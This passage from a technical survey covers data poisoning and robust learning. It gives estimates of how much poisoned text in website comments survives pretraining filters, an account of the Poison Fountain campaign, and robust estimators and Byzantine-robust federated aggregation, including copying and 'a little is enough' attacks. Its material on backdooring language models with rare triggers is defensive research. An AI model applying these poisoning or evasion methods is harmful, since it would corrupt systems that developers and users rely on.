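| Very heavy tail, q = 1.5 | 7 | 22 |
| Heavy tail, q = 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Lighter tail, q = 4 | 22 | 1,000 |

In the smooth case it would fall by a factor of 10,000. The entry for q = 2 with ample data agrees with the earlier result for clipped gradients, where the error was of order √ε and its square was therefore of order ε.

When there are few examples per parameter, a poisoned example may affect a parameter that few clean examples affect. The clean data can't offset the poison there, so a few parameters are badly wrong and the rest are unaffected. With ample data, the poison instead shifts every parameter slightly. A rare trigger resembles an extreme case of having few examples per parameter, which may be why backdoors need so little poison.

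The exact results are for a simplified linear regression in which each example affects only one parameter, and simulations of that model matched the predicted exponents. But the link to language models depends on further assumptions about how training proceeds, and Halder and colleagues call for more experiments with small ε. They used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do, so their power law may not hold at one part in a million.

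### Does poison on the web reach the training data?

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training sets, but a real attacker would have to get them past the crawler and the filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) estimated how much poisoned text would survive if someone posted it in the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers inserted the comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. They then ran the pages through the filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

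| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The inserted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The final 0.13% is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. At the 0.13% rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take attempts on nearly 190,000 pages. The filters removed most pages with or without poison. Of the pages that reached them, 5.5% passed with poison and 7.2% without it. The filters evaluate whole pages, so they weren't designed to detect one malicious comment below a good article.

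Online advertisements didn't work for poisoning training data, because the text that the crawler saves doesn't include them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests, this rewriting removed poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the false or biased claims survived.

The last finding makes it risky to combine the 0.13% with the 250 documents. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested most thoroughly relies on gibberish, which rewriting would remove. Their poisoned documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, while the inserted comments averaged under 40 words. Graf and colleagues show that injected text can plausibly reach a training set, but nobody has shown that 250 such comments would create a working backdoor.

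Researchers tested whether comments could bias a model towards one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on clean data, preferred the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. This rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. After instruction tuning, the figures were 53.6% and 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for the clean model. The larger models lost more of the bias than the smaller ones, which is encouraging, but 1.3 billion parameters is very small by current standards.

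The 0.13% could be too high, because many websites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. It also comes from a single set of filters, and commercial developers may use very different ones. Developers could lower the risk by filtering comments separately from articles, or by comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. But removing all comments would make the training data less varied, because many honest comments contain useful information.

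### People who want to poison models

There is good evidence that some people want to damage AI systems this way. In January 2026 a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to hide links to poisoned data where AI companies' crawlers would find them. The data are computer code with logic errors and other bugs. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the campaign's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the campaign work for major American AI companies.

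Landymore documents no effect on any deployed model. His article appeared about a week after the campaign began, when it was unclear how many website owners would take part or whether AI companies could easily filter out the faulty code. The article is therefore evidence of intent, but it doesn't show whether the campaign has done any damage since.

The campaign's stated goal is also harder to achieve than planting a backdoor. The working code in the training data counteracts faulty code that has no trigger, so the effect depends much more on the fraction of the data that is corrupted. A few hundred bad files would probably make little difference to a model trained on millions of good ones.

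## From 2016: estimation with many dimensions and mostly untrusted data

The cleaning rules that Koh and colleagues defeated check one point at a time, so they miss groups of points that do damage together even though each point looks harmless. In 2016 two groups found fast ways to detect such points by their combined effect on the variance. Their methods are for data in which each point consists of many numbers, where the median can be worse than the plain average.

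### Small errors in many coordinates

Suppose n = 1,000,000 sources each send a list of d = 10,000 numbers, such as word frequencies. An honest list is the unknown mean μ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. An estimate's error is its Euclidean distance from μ. If every source is honest, the average of the lists has an error of about √(d/n) = 0.1.

Now suppose 10% of the sources send a list that is exactly 1 above μ in every coordinate. Each number is only one standard deviation too high, so checking the numbers one at a time doesn't expose these lists. Checking their distance from μ doesn't either, because they are √d = 100 away and so is a typical honest list, whose 10,000 squared deviations average 1 each.

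The bad lists raise the average by 0.1 in each coordinate. The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately, rises by 0.14, as it did for the ten bad weather stations. An error of 0.14 is small in one coordinate, but across d coordinates the total distance from the true value is 0.14√d. The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists, also grows with √d.

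| Estimate | Error, d = 1 | Error, d = 100 | Error, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.14 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Geometric median | 0.14 | 1.1 | 11 |

The average can still be much worse than either median, since a single list with enormous values can move it anywhere. But a developer can easily delete such lists before averaging.

In the 1970s Tukey proposed another generalization of the median, which considers the data from every direction at once and keeps the error at order ε in any number of dimensions. But computing it is NP-hard. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes a brute-force alternative that takes an ordinary median along roughly 2^d directions (about 10^30 for d = 100) and combines the results. In 1997 Huber complained that then-recent robust regression methods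 seemed impractical even for a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### Harmful points raise the variance

The solution was to stop trying to find every bad list. If the 100,000 bad lists lay 100 away from μ in random directions, nobody could tell them from honest ones, but they would largely cancel out and move the average by only about 0.03. To move it by 10, they would all have to lie in the same direction from μ.

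Suppose the bad points move the average by Δ in some direction. They make up a fraction ε of the data, so in that direction they must lie Δ/ε from the true mean on average. The average of their squared distances is at least (Δ/ε)², and they therefore add at least

ε · (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε

to the variance around the true mean. In the example this is 10²/0.1 = 1,000, in a direction where honest lists have a variance of 1. Measured around the average of all the lists, which the bad ones have shifted, the variance is still about 900.

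A developer can find the direction from the data's covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction in which the data vary most, and standard software can compute it without trying directions one by one.

### The filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, turned this observation into an algorithm, the filter:

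1. Delete points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction v with the largest variance. If this variance is not much larger than honest data would have, report the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the centre along v. Find a distance beyond which there are many more points than honest data would produce, and delete the points beyond it.
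5. Go back to step 2.

In the example, the standard deviation along v is 30 and the bad lists lie 90 from the average. That is exactly three standard deviations, so a rule that deletes everything more than three away would fail, as it did for the stations stuck at 120 °C. The filter instead compares the points with the spread that honest data should have, which is 1. The median works well again along a single direction, and hardly any of the 900,000 honest lists lie more than 5 from it. The bad lists lie 100 away, so one round removes all of them.

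More careful manipulators can spread their points over several directions, so that the filter needs more rounds, and can place some points where the filter will delete honest ones too. But for normal data, at least two thirds of the points deleted in each round are bad, so if there are 100,000 bad points, the filter deletes at most 50,000 honest points by the time it has removed all the bad ones.

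Some bad points may remain, but they can't do much harm. Suppose the filter stops once the largest variance is below 1.5. If the honest lists still have a variance of 1 in every direction, a remaining 10% of bad lists can shift the average by at most about 0.26, compared with 10 at the start. More generally, if the largest variance is 1 + s, the error is at most a constant times

δ + √(εs),

where δ is how far the honest average can move when someone deletes a fraction ε of the honest points. The developer can calculate s from the data without knowing which points are bad.

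Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) independently found a different method in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*. They point out that the direction of largest variance may be unrelated to the shift. A manipulator could place a tenth of the bad points far out on both sides of the mean as decoys, and put the rest closer in, all at one point in a different direction. The filter would remove the decoys first and find the others in a later round. Their method instead splits the space into two halves, one with the d/2 directions of most variance and the other with the rest.

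The plain average is safe in the low-variance half. A large shift there would need a large variance, and all d/2 directions in the other half would then have at least as much, which isn't possible once the most distant points are gone. The method therefore keeps the average for the low-variance half, repeats the procedure in the other half, and takes a median when only one dimension is left. For d = 10,000 this takes about 14 rounds. The error for normal data with equal variances is of order ε√(log d), which grows very slowly with d. The factor √(log d) is 3.0 for ten thousand dimensions and 4.6 for a billion. Their program needed only a few seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points in 500 dimensions.

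### Error rates and the assumptions behind them

With enough points, the filter's error does not grow with d, but it does depend on what one can assume about the honest data. The table leaves out constant factors, and the first two rows apply when the variance is 1 in every direction.

| Assumption about honest points | Order of the error | Error at ε = 1% | Points needed for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
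| Known covariance, tails as light as a normal distribution's | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.02 | 100 million |
| Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 10 million |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.1σ | 1 million |

Estimation needs the fewest points under the weakest assumption only because the guaranteed accuracy is also lowest there. The error is of the same order as that of a trimmed mean in one dimension.

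As in one dimension, no method can guarantee an error below order ε for normal data. The extra factor √(log(1/ε)) is about 2 at ε = 1%, and Diakonikolas and Kane cite evidence that fast methods cannot avoid it. If the adversary can delete honest points as well as add bad ones, any method that uses only averages computed from the data needs more than polynomial time to remove this factor. Most known algorithms work this way, though not all conceivable ones do.

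"Known covariance" is a strong condition. If honest data may have any variance in any direction, a large variance is not evidence of bad points. One can estimate the covariance robustly first, but for normal data this requires on the order of d²/ε² points, or a trillion for the example in the table.

The assumption in the last row is easier to defend, but it provides no tail shape to compare the points with. The filter instead deletes points at random, each with a probability that increases with its squared distance along v. If honest points have variance at most 1 and the observed variance is 9, the bad points account for most of the squared distance, so the filter deletes more bad points than honest ones on average.

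### Tests on simulated and genetic data

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, tested the filter on normally distributed data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% bad points. Its error was almost the same as that of averaging only the honest points. The errors of the plain average, the geometric median and simple outlier deletion all grew with the dimension. The method of Lai and colleagues did well, but not quite as well as the filter.

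A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often deleted no outliers at all because its thresholds were too conservative. Diakonikolas and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the filter deleted between half and one and a half times the expected share of bad points. This improved the accuracy a lot, but it requires a reasonable guess at ε. They also used 1,000 points per dimension, far more than many real datasets have.

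Their test on real data used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, summarized as 20 numbers per person. Plotting the two directions of greatest variation gives a recognizable map of Europe. The researchers added artificial bad points, which ruined the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed data from some real people, especially those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data were from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues think any robust method would treat them as outliers.

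That is acceptable if the aim is to draw a map of mostly western Europeans. It would be a serious fault in a medical model that is also meant for patients in Turkey. If 1% of sources are 30 standard deviations from the rest in some direction, they add about 9 to the variance there, whether they are honest or bad. The filter can therefore remove small honest groups while protecting the majority's mean.

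### Faster methods and their hidden constants

Later research has made the algorithms much faster in theory. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies*, a 2025 paper, restates a theorem by Depersin and Lecué with all its constants. Their method divides the points into blocks and runs in time nearly proportional to the amount of data. The method assumes only that the uncorrupted points have a finite covariance.

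The constants are discouraging, however. *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) requires at least 300 blocks per bad point, so the theorem covers at most one bad point in 300. Suppose there are three million points in 10,000 dimensions, with standard deviation σ in every direction, and 0.1% of them are bad. The guaranteed error is then about 71,000σ, while a single point picked at random would probably be within about 100σ of the mean. With three million points, the guarantee is worse than this naive choice in any number of dimensions. The method may work far better than its proof guarantees, since theorists rarely try to make such constants small, but a running time and an order of error are little evidence of whether a method is useful.

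Other work exploits sparsity, where only s of the mean's d coordinates differ from zero, as when a disease affects a few dozen genes out of thousands. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) estimates such means in time that grows roughly as d². Increasing its parameter L reduces the error but lengthens the running time, which contains a power of s that grows with L. When only the variance is bounded, the error is of order s^(1/(2L))√ε. With s = 100, the first factor is 10 for L = 1 and 1.6 for L = 5. Some versions run in time that grows more slowly than d², but they need more data.

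Some problems still have no fast solution of this kind. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) studies a different model of contamination, and its estimator for many dimensions solves a one-dimensional problem in each of exponentially many directions. The filter made this brute-force approach unnecessary for ordinary contamination.

### When at most half the data are good

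All these methods require an honest majority. Charikar and colleagues studied what is possible without one. If the honest fraction α = 1 − ε is ½, the data could contain two identical clouds of points far apart, one honest and one bad. As with the two equally large groups of raters earlier, nothing in the data indicates which is honest. With α = ⅓, there could be three such clouds.

No method can guarantee a single good answer in this case, but an algorithm can return both centres. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. The length of the list depends on α, not on the number of points or dimensions. Bad points that resemble the honest ones can't shift the answer much, and those that differ a lot form separate clusters, which only add entries to the list.

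For honest data with variance at most σ² in every direction, Charikar and colleagues obtain an error of order σ/√α, up to logarithmic factors. The variance argument explains this bound. Suppose a group of points has variance at most a few times σ² in every direction, and a fraction α of the points are honest. If the honest points' mean lies at distance D from the group's mean, the honest points add at least αD² to the variance along the line between the two means. So D can't be much more than σ/√α. In any number of dimensions, σ/√α is about 3σ with 10% honest data and 10σ with 1%.

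Their algorithm fits a model to all the data and removes the points responsible for a poor fit. It then looks for clusters and runs again on each. It applies to any problem with a convex loss, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. When nearly all the data are honest, the filter has the better guarantee because its error shrinks with ε.

The same guarantee helps when nobody is malicious. If a dataset mixes several honest groups, we can treat any one as the "good" data and the rest as bad. Charikar and colleagues show that we can separate the groups if their means are more than about σ/√α apart, where α is the smallest group's share. This requires no assumption about the shape of the other groups, so it is a useful alternative to the mixture models discussed earlier.

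### Choosing from the list

With a small trusted sample, a learner can pick the right answer from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this setting, with many untrusted points and a few trusted ones, semi-verified learning. They expect about log(m) trusted points to be enough to choose among m candidates.

The logarithm comes from how quickly a wrong candidate loses. Suppose that whenever we compare the right candidate with a wrong one, each trusted point favours the right one with probability 0.9. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given wrong candidate wins or ties after t points is at most exp(−0.32t). The chance that any of the m candidates does so is at most m times that. To keep it below 1%, we need

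t ≥ ln(100m)/0.32.

This gives 22 trusted points for 10 candidates, 36 for a thousand and 58 for a million.

Even when we have some trusted points, untrusted data is useful in high dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, the average of 22 trusted points has an error of about σ√(10,000/22) = 21σ. With 10% honest data, an entry in the list is accurate to about 3σ, ignoring constants and logarithms. We would need about 1,000 trusted points to match that with trusted data alone. In 10 dimensions, the average of the 22 trusted points has an error of only 0.7σ, so we could throw the untrusted data away. The trusted sample also has to come from the distribution of interest. If it comes from the wrong population, we will reliably choose the wrong candidate.

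### Knowing which points share a source

Decentralized data often arrive with an account name or a device number, and this is valuable even if every source is anonymous. Qiao and Valiant show that with k points per source, an estimate of a distribution can have an error of order

η + ε/√k,

where η again bounds the differences among honest sources. This matches their lower bound up to a constant factor. For ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the second term is 0.01. Without knowing the sources it would be of order ε, or 0.1.

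A keyboard example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose people who type "fro" mean "for" half the time and "from" half the time. Each phone supplies 100 examples, and on 10% of the phones someone has changed every answer to "from". If the developer pools all the examples, the estimated share of "from" rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The estimate is off by 0.05 for each word, for a total error of 0.1.

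If the developer knows which examples come from the same phone, they can first calculate the share of "from" on each phone. On honest phones this share has a standard deviation of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, so the bad phones, with a share of 100%, stand out. Even if the bad phones report a more plausible share, they can move the median share by only 0.14 standard deviations, which is 0.007. The errors for the two words add up to 0.014. With larger batches, the share varies less between honest phones, so a shift of 0.14 standard deviations is a smaller error.

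Larger batches still don't reduce η: if all honest users lean towards "from" by the same amount, so does the median phone.

With many possible words, the errors add up, as they did across coordinates. Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm handles this by estimating the total probability of every possible set of words. For 20 words there are about a million sets, and for 100 words about 10^30. A second algorithm avoids estimating every set, but its running time grows exponentially with k, and it requires all honest sources to have exactly the same distribution. They left open whether a fast method could do as well. Their proof requires ε below 1/900, so the theorem doesn't cover the example with ε = 0.1, which only illustrates the formula.

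The gain also depends on counting sources correctly. Someone who registers a thousand accounts counts as a thousand sources, and ε rises accordingly.

### Weighting sources by a trusted sample

Qiao and Valiant treat a source as either good or bad. Konstantinov and Lampert give each source a weight according to how well it matches a trusted sample. They derive the weights from their error bound, described at the start, by minimizing the parts of it that depend most on them:

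Σ wᵢDᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The bound includes the largest gap in loss between source i and the target, and Dᵢ is an estimate of that gap from the trusted sample. The second term is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to its amount of data, so the method uses all the data equally if λ is very large. If λ is close to zero, it uses only the trusted sample. Cross-validation on the trusted sample sets λ.

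Suppose the trusted sample and nine other sources have 100 points each, and λ = 1. Using the trusted sample alone gives a total of √(1/100) = 0.1. If D is the same for all nine other sources, equal weights give a total of 0.9D + √(1/1,000), which is below 0.1 when D is below about 0.076. So the method can give weight to somewhat unsuitable data if they enlarge the sample enough.

To estimate Dᵢ for yes-or-no labels, Konstantinov and Lampert flip the labels in one of the two datasets and train a classifier on both together. If the classifier does well, it is mostly right about the original labels in one dataset and mostly wrong about those in the other, so the source is a poor match. Sources can do this calculation themselves without revealing their data. A dishonest source could lie about the result, so Konstantinov and Lampert suggest using secure hardware.

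In their largest text experiment, a classifier had to tell positive from negative reviews of one Amazon product, using 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of 956 others. The error rates, averaged over all products, were as follows.

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Weighted sources | 28.9% |
| Trusted reviews only | 30.1% |
| All reviews with equal weight | 31.2% |
| Geometric median of separately trained models | 32.9% |
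| Robust loss on all reviews | 35.3% |

The improvement over the trusted reviews alone is real but small for more than 95,000 extra reviews. The robust methods did worse than pooling all the reviews. This makes sense because a median of models trained on different products suits a typical product, and the goal was to do well on a particular one.

A second set of experiments used photographs of animals to predict 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. The data consisted of 500 trusted images and 59 sources with 500 images each. The researchers corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways, including shuffled labels, blurred images and swapped colours. The table shows in how many of the 510 combinations of attribute and corruption weighting was clearly better, meaning that the gap between the two methods was larger than their standard deviations combined.

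| Corrupted sources, out of 59 | Better than trusted images only | Better than all data | Better than the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 | 32 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 | 338 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 | 504 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 | 497 |

In the remaining cases shown here, there was no clear difference, and weighting was never clearly worse. Weighting still worked when most sources were bad, as we would expect from semi-verified learning. When every source was bad, it did as well as training on the trusted images alone, which was the best available option.

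However, none of the six corruptions was designed to fool the method. If 1% of a source's points are poisoned and the rest match the target, any rule's error rate on that source is within one percentage point of its error rate on the target. The source would therefore keep nearly its full weight, even though 1% would be far more than enough for the language-model backdoors described earlier.

### Large neural networks

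In principle, these methods extend to almost any kind of training, because each step needs the average gradient and a developer could replace the plain average with a robust one. Diakonikolas and Kane present robust mean estimation as a building block for this purpose, and in 2019 they described the early results in adversarial machine learning as proofs of concept. The experiments in this section only estimated means and covariances or trained linear classifiers. The animal experiments used a neural network to turn the photographs into numbers, but did not train it on the corrupted data.

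The theorems don't apply directly to large networks. A gradient has one coordinate per parameter, so with a billion parameters and ε = 1%, even the least demanding row of the table of error rates requires about 100 billion gradients, all computed at the same step. The guarantee also requires honest gradients to have bounded variance in every direction, and text in a rare language may well produce gradients that lie far from the rest. Charikar and colleagues' results also assume a convex loss, which deep networks don't have.

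A developer can avoid the problem of dimension by applying the filter to a few hundred summary features instead of the full gradient. This may work well in practice, but the guarantee covers only the average of those features, and an attacker can try to do damage the features don't capture.

A network can have a backdoor even if the average gradient is almost exactly right. If one document in a million is poisoned, the best general guarantee for the average gradient is an error of order σ√ε, or a thousandth of a standard deviation. A backdoor with a rare trigger doesn't have to shift the average by more than that. An accurate average therefore protects well against a general loss of quality, but it isn't evidence that a network has no hidden behaviour.

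## From 2017: federated learning, where an honest outlier can look like an attacker

The filter and similar methods require access to the data, or at least to a summary of each point. In federated learning, many sources, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together while keeping their raw data. The server that coordinates them has only what they send back, so it can't compare a strange contribution with the data behind it.

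### Federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2017. It repeats four steps.

1. The server sends the current model to a sample of the sources.
2. Each of these sources improves the model with several steps of gradient descent on its own data.
3. Each source sends back the change in the model's parameters, called its update.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to sources with more data, and adds the result to the model.

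Sending a large model back and forth is slow, so sources save time by taking several gradient steps per round. If they took only one, the method would amount to ordinary gradient descent on everyone's data. With more steps, each source's copy of the model moves towards the one that suits its own data, and the average of those copies can be far from the best shared model.

Suppose two diners rate dishes, as in the earlier example, and the model is a single slope θ. Diner A likes spice, with a best slope of 1, and tries everything from mild to very hot, so x² averages 9. Diner B dislikes spice, with a best slope of −1, and orders mostly average dishes, so x² averages 1. Apart from noise, the mean squared error over both diners is

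½[9(θ − 1)² + (θ + 1)²],

which is lowest at θ = 0.8. If each diner's phone fits its own slope completely before reporting, the server averages 1 and −1 and gets 0. The error there is 5, compared with 1.8 at the best slope.

The amount of this damage depends on the number of local steps. If one step closes 45% of the gap to A's best slope and 5% of the gap to B's, the method's slope settles at 0.80 with one step per round, at 0.43 with ten and at 0.04 with fifty. More rounds don't help, because the slope has already stopped changing.

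Averaging also lets a single source control the result if it knows what the others will send. With 100 equally weighted sources, one source can make the average update equal any v it chooses by sending 100v minus the sum of the other 99 updates. A source that may send anything, through fault or malice, is called Byzantine.

### Looking for a typical update

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule meant to limit the effect of bad sources. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, examine three widely used rules: the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum. The two medians work on updates just as they did on lists of numbers in the previous section. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in 2017. Let u₁ to u_N be the updates from N sources, at most b of which are Byzantine. Krum scores each update by summing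 its squared distances to the N − b − 2 updates nearest to it, then uses only the update with the lowest score.

Most of the early work on such rules assumed that all honest sources draw their data from the same distribution. Honest updates then differ only through sampling noise, which shrinks if every source uses more data per update. So an update far from the others is probably bad, and updates near the middle are about equally good. Krum relies heavily on this assumption because it keeps only one update.

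When honest sources differ, there may be no typical update. Suppose 51 honest sources send −1 and 50 honest sources send +1. The average is about −0.01, but all three rules return −1, the same result they would give without the other 50 sources. More data per source doesn't help, because the difference between the groups isn't noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with no attacker. They made each digit about half as common as the one before, so the most common appeared 500 times as often as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and divided them into equal parts, one per source, so about half the sources held only the most common digit. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. When every source had the same mix of digits, all four methods scored about 98% or more.

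An accuracy of 80% or 90% is worse than it sounds, because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images. The three most common digits made up about 87% of them, so a model could score about 87% without ever recognizing the other seven. Karimireddy and colleagues say the models did roughly this, learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest.

### Attacking by copying

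An attacker can produce the same imbalance in balanced data. In the copying attack that Karimireddy and colleagues designed, every Byzantine source sends the same update as one chosen honest source. The attackers watch the updates for a while, find the direction in which honest updates vary most and copy the source that lies furthest along it. Any check that rejects the copies also rejects the honest original, unless it looks for exact duplicates, which the attackers could avoid by adding a little noise.

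In the experiment, 5 of 25 sources were Byzantine, so ε was 20%. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the 18 nearest others. Suppose all honest updates are equally far apart, with squared distance D². An ordinary honest source scores 18D². The copied source has five copies at distance zero, so it scores only 13D², and Krum selects it or one of its copies in every round.

Every rule stayed above 90% accuracy when all honest sources had the same mix of digits. When each source held different digits, Krum fell to 37.33%, the coordinate-wise median to 64.27% and the geometric median to 78.93%. Averaging did best, at 92.73%, because five copies only raise one source's share of the average from 5% to 24%. The usual defences therefore made this attack much more harmful, although plain averaging remains unsafe because a single extreme update can ruin it.

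### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy resembles median-of-means, with sources in place of data points. In every round, the server

1. shuffles the updates at random,
2. divides them into buckets of s updates each,
3. averages the updates in each bucket, and
4. applies Krum or a median to the bucket averages.

For the 101 sources that send −1 or +1, each bucket of two averages −1, 0 or 1, and about half the buckets average 0. The median of the bucket averages is therefore almost certain to be 0, which is close to the true average.

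Averaging updates in buckets of s divides the expected squared distance between two honest contributions by s. But one Byzantine source corrupts its bucket's average, so the share of bad contributions can grow by a factor of s. With 25 sources, 5 of them Byzantine, and buckets of two, up to 5 of the 13 buckets are bad, or 38%. With buckets of three, up to 5 of the 9 would be bad, which is more than half, and a median could fail completely.

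The table shows accuracy with buckets of two. All its columns are for sources that held different digits.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Copying attack | Copying attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.75% | 98.74% | 92.73% | 92.67% |
| Krum | 89.90% | 93.27% | 37.33% | 53.15% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36% | 95.59% | 64.27% | 78.60% |
| Geometric median | 82.60% | 97.34% | 78.93% | 91.17% |
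| Centred clipping | 98.78% | 98.75% | 91.53% | 92.56% |

Bucketing restores nearly all of the geometric median's accuracy, but even with it, Krum gets almost half the digits wrong under attack. Centred clipping, the rule in the last row, hardly needs bucketing. It starts from a guess v at the average, caps the length of each difference uᵢ − v at τ, and adds the mean of the capped differences to v. Honest sources that differ from the rest therefore keep some influence. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend this rule, although a good τ depends on how far apart the honest updates are, which the server doesn't know. They set τ with a simple formula that worked in their experiments.

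With suitable buckets, Krum and the geometric median provably have an expected squared error of order ερ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. For the coordinate-wise median, this guarantee is weaker by a factor equal to the number of parameters. The error is zero if ε is zero, so a defence of this kind should add little error when nobody attacks.

Attackers can also spread the damage over many rounds. In an attack known as "a little is enough", they send the honest average minus a small multiple of the standard deviation (about 0.25 in these experiments). No single round looks suspicious, but the errors all point the same way and add up. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that a rule can't guarantee success on its own if shuffling the updates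 between sources never changes its result.

The server therefore needs some memory of what each source sent before. Karimireddy and colleagues have each source send a running average of its gradients,

m ← βm + (1 − β)g,

where g is the latest gradient. With β = 0.9 this averages over about ten rounds, which leaves much less noise for an attacker to hide in. It doesn't reduce the differences between sources, because someone who holds only pictures of sevens still holds only sevens ten rounds later.

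### Why no rule can remove the error

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid the remaining error. Their proof compares two possible worlds. In both, the model is a single number θ, and source i has the loss ½(θ − cᵢ)², where cᵢ is c or 0. A fraction ε of the sources behave as if their best model were c, and the rest as if theirs were 0.

If every source is honest, the best shared model is the average, εc. If the sources that report c are hostile, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Since the two right answers are εc apart, that answer is off by at least εc/2 in at least one case.

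The size of this error depends on how different honest sources may be. Let ζ² be the average squared distance between an honest source's gradient and the average honest gradient. In the world where everyone is honest,

ζ² = ε(1 − ε)c².

The squared error is therefore at least

(εc/2)² = εζ²/(4(1 − ε)) ≥ εζ²/4.

With ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, c is 3.33 and the best shared model is either 0.33 or 0. The safest answer is halfway between them, which is off by 0.17 in both cases. In the weather example, 90 stations would report 20 °C and 10 would report 23.3 °C. The city's average is 20.33 °C if the ten warm stations are honest and 20 °C if someone has tampered with them.

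| Fraction ε | Report of the unusual sources, c | Right answer if they are honest | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

More rounds, more data per source and faster computers do not change these errors. They are of order ζ√ε, just as the error for points with finite variance is of order σ√ε. But here the extremes are whole people or devices, so ignoring them discards their contributions.

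The table also depends on the server having no other information. With a trusted sample from the population, or an inspection of one of the warm weather stations, the server could tell the worlds apart. Federated learning makes such checks harder by design, since its main attraction is that nobody has to hand over data.

### When one model fits every source

The two-world argument works only if different models fit different honest sources best. If one model fits all of them perfectly, such as a network that recognizes every digit regardless of who wrote it, every honest gradient is zero at that model. As training approaches it, the honest gradients become more alike, and an attacker who keeps pushing toward a different model becomes easy to spot.

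Karimireddy and colleagues express this as

average of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ B²‖∇L(θ)‖²,

where Lᵢ is the loss on source i and L is the average loss over honest sources. The right-hand side is zero wherever ∇L is zero, so honest disagreement has to vanish there too. They prove that training can then reach a point where the gradient of the honest loss is zero, despite Byzantine sources, if B² is below 1/(60cε). In this condition c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule.

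Large networks are more likely to come close to this case, since they can fit almost any training data. In experiments on digits, Karimireddy and colleagues found that B² fell as the network grew. But as with the diners, even a very large network can fit people who disagree only if its input identifies them. A network may also fit every source by memorizing their examples, so a good fit is little evidence of how well it will do on sources that never took part.

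### A tolerance below one half

Most real cases lie between perfect agreement and a fixed amount of disagreement. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, cover both with the condition

average of ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L(θ)‖².

G is the disagreement that can remain at the best shared model, and B limits how quickly the disagreement grows as the model moves away. Earlier theory mostly set B to zero, which doesn't work even for fitting a straight line. Suppose one source has the loss ½θ² and another has a loss that doesn't depend on θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the average squared difference from the mean is θ²/4, and no fixed G can bound it for every θ. With B = 1 and G = 0, the condition holds exactly.

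They prove that no method can give a useful guarantee unless

ε < 1/(2 + B²).

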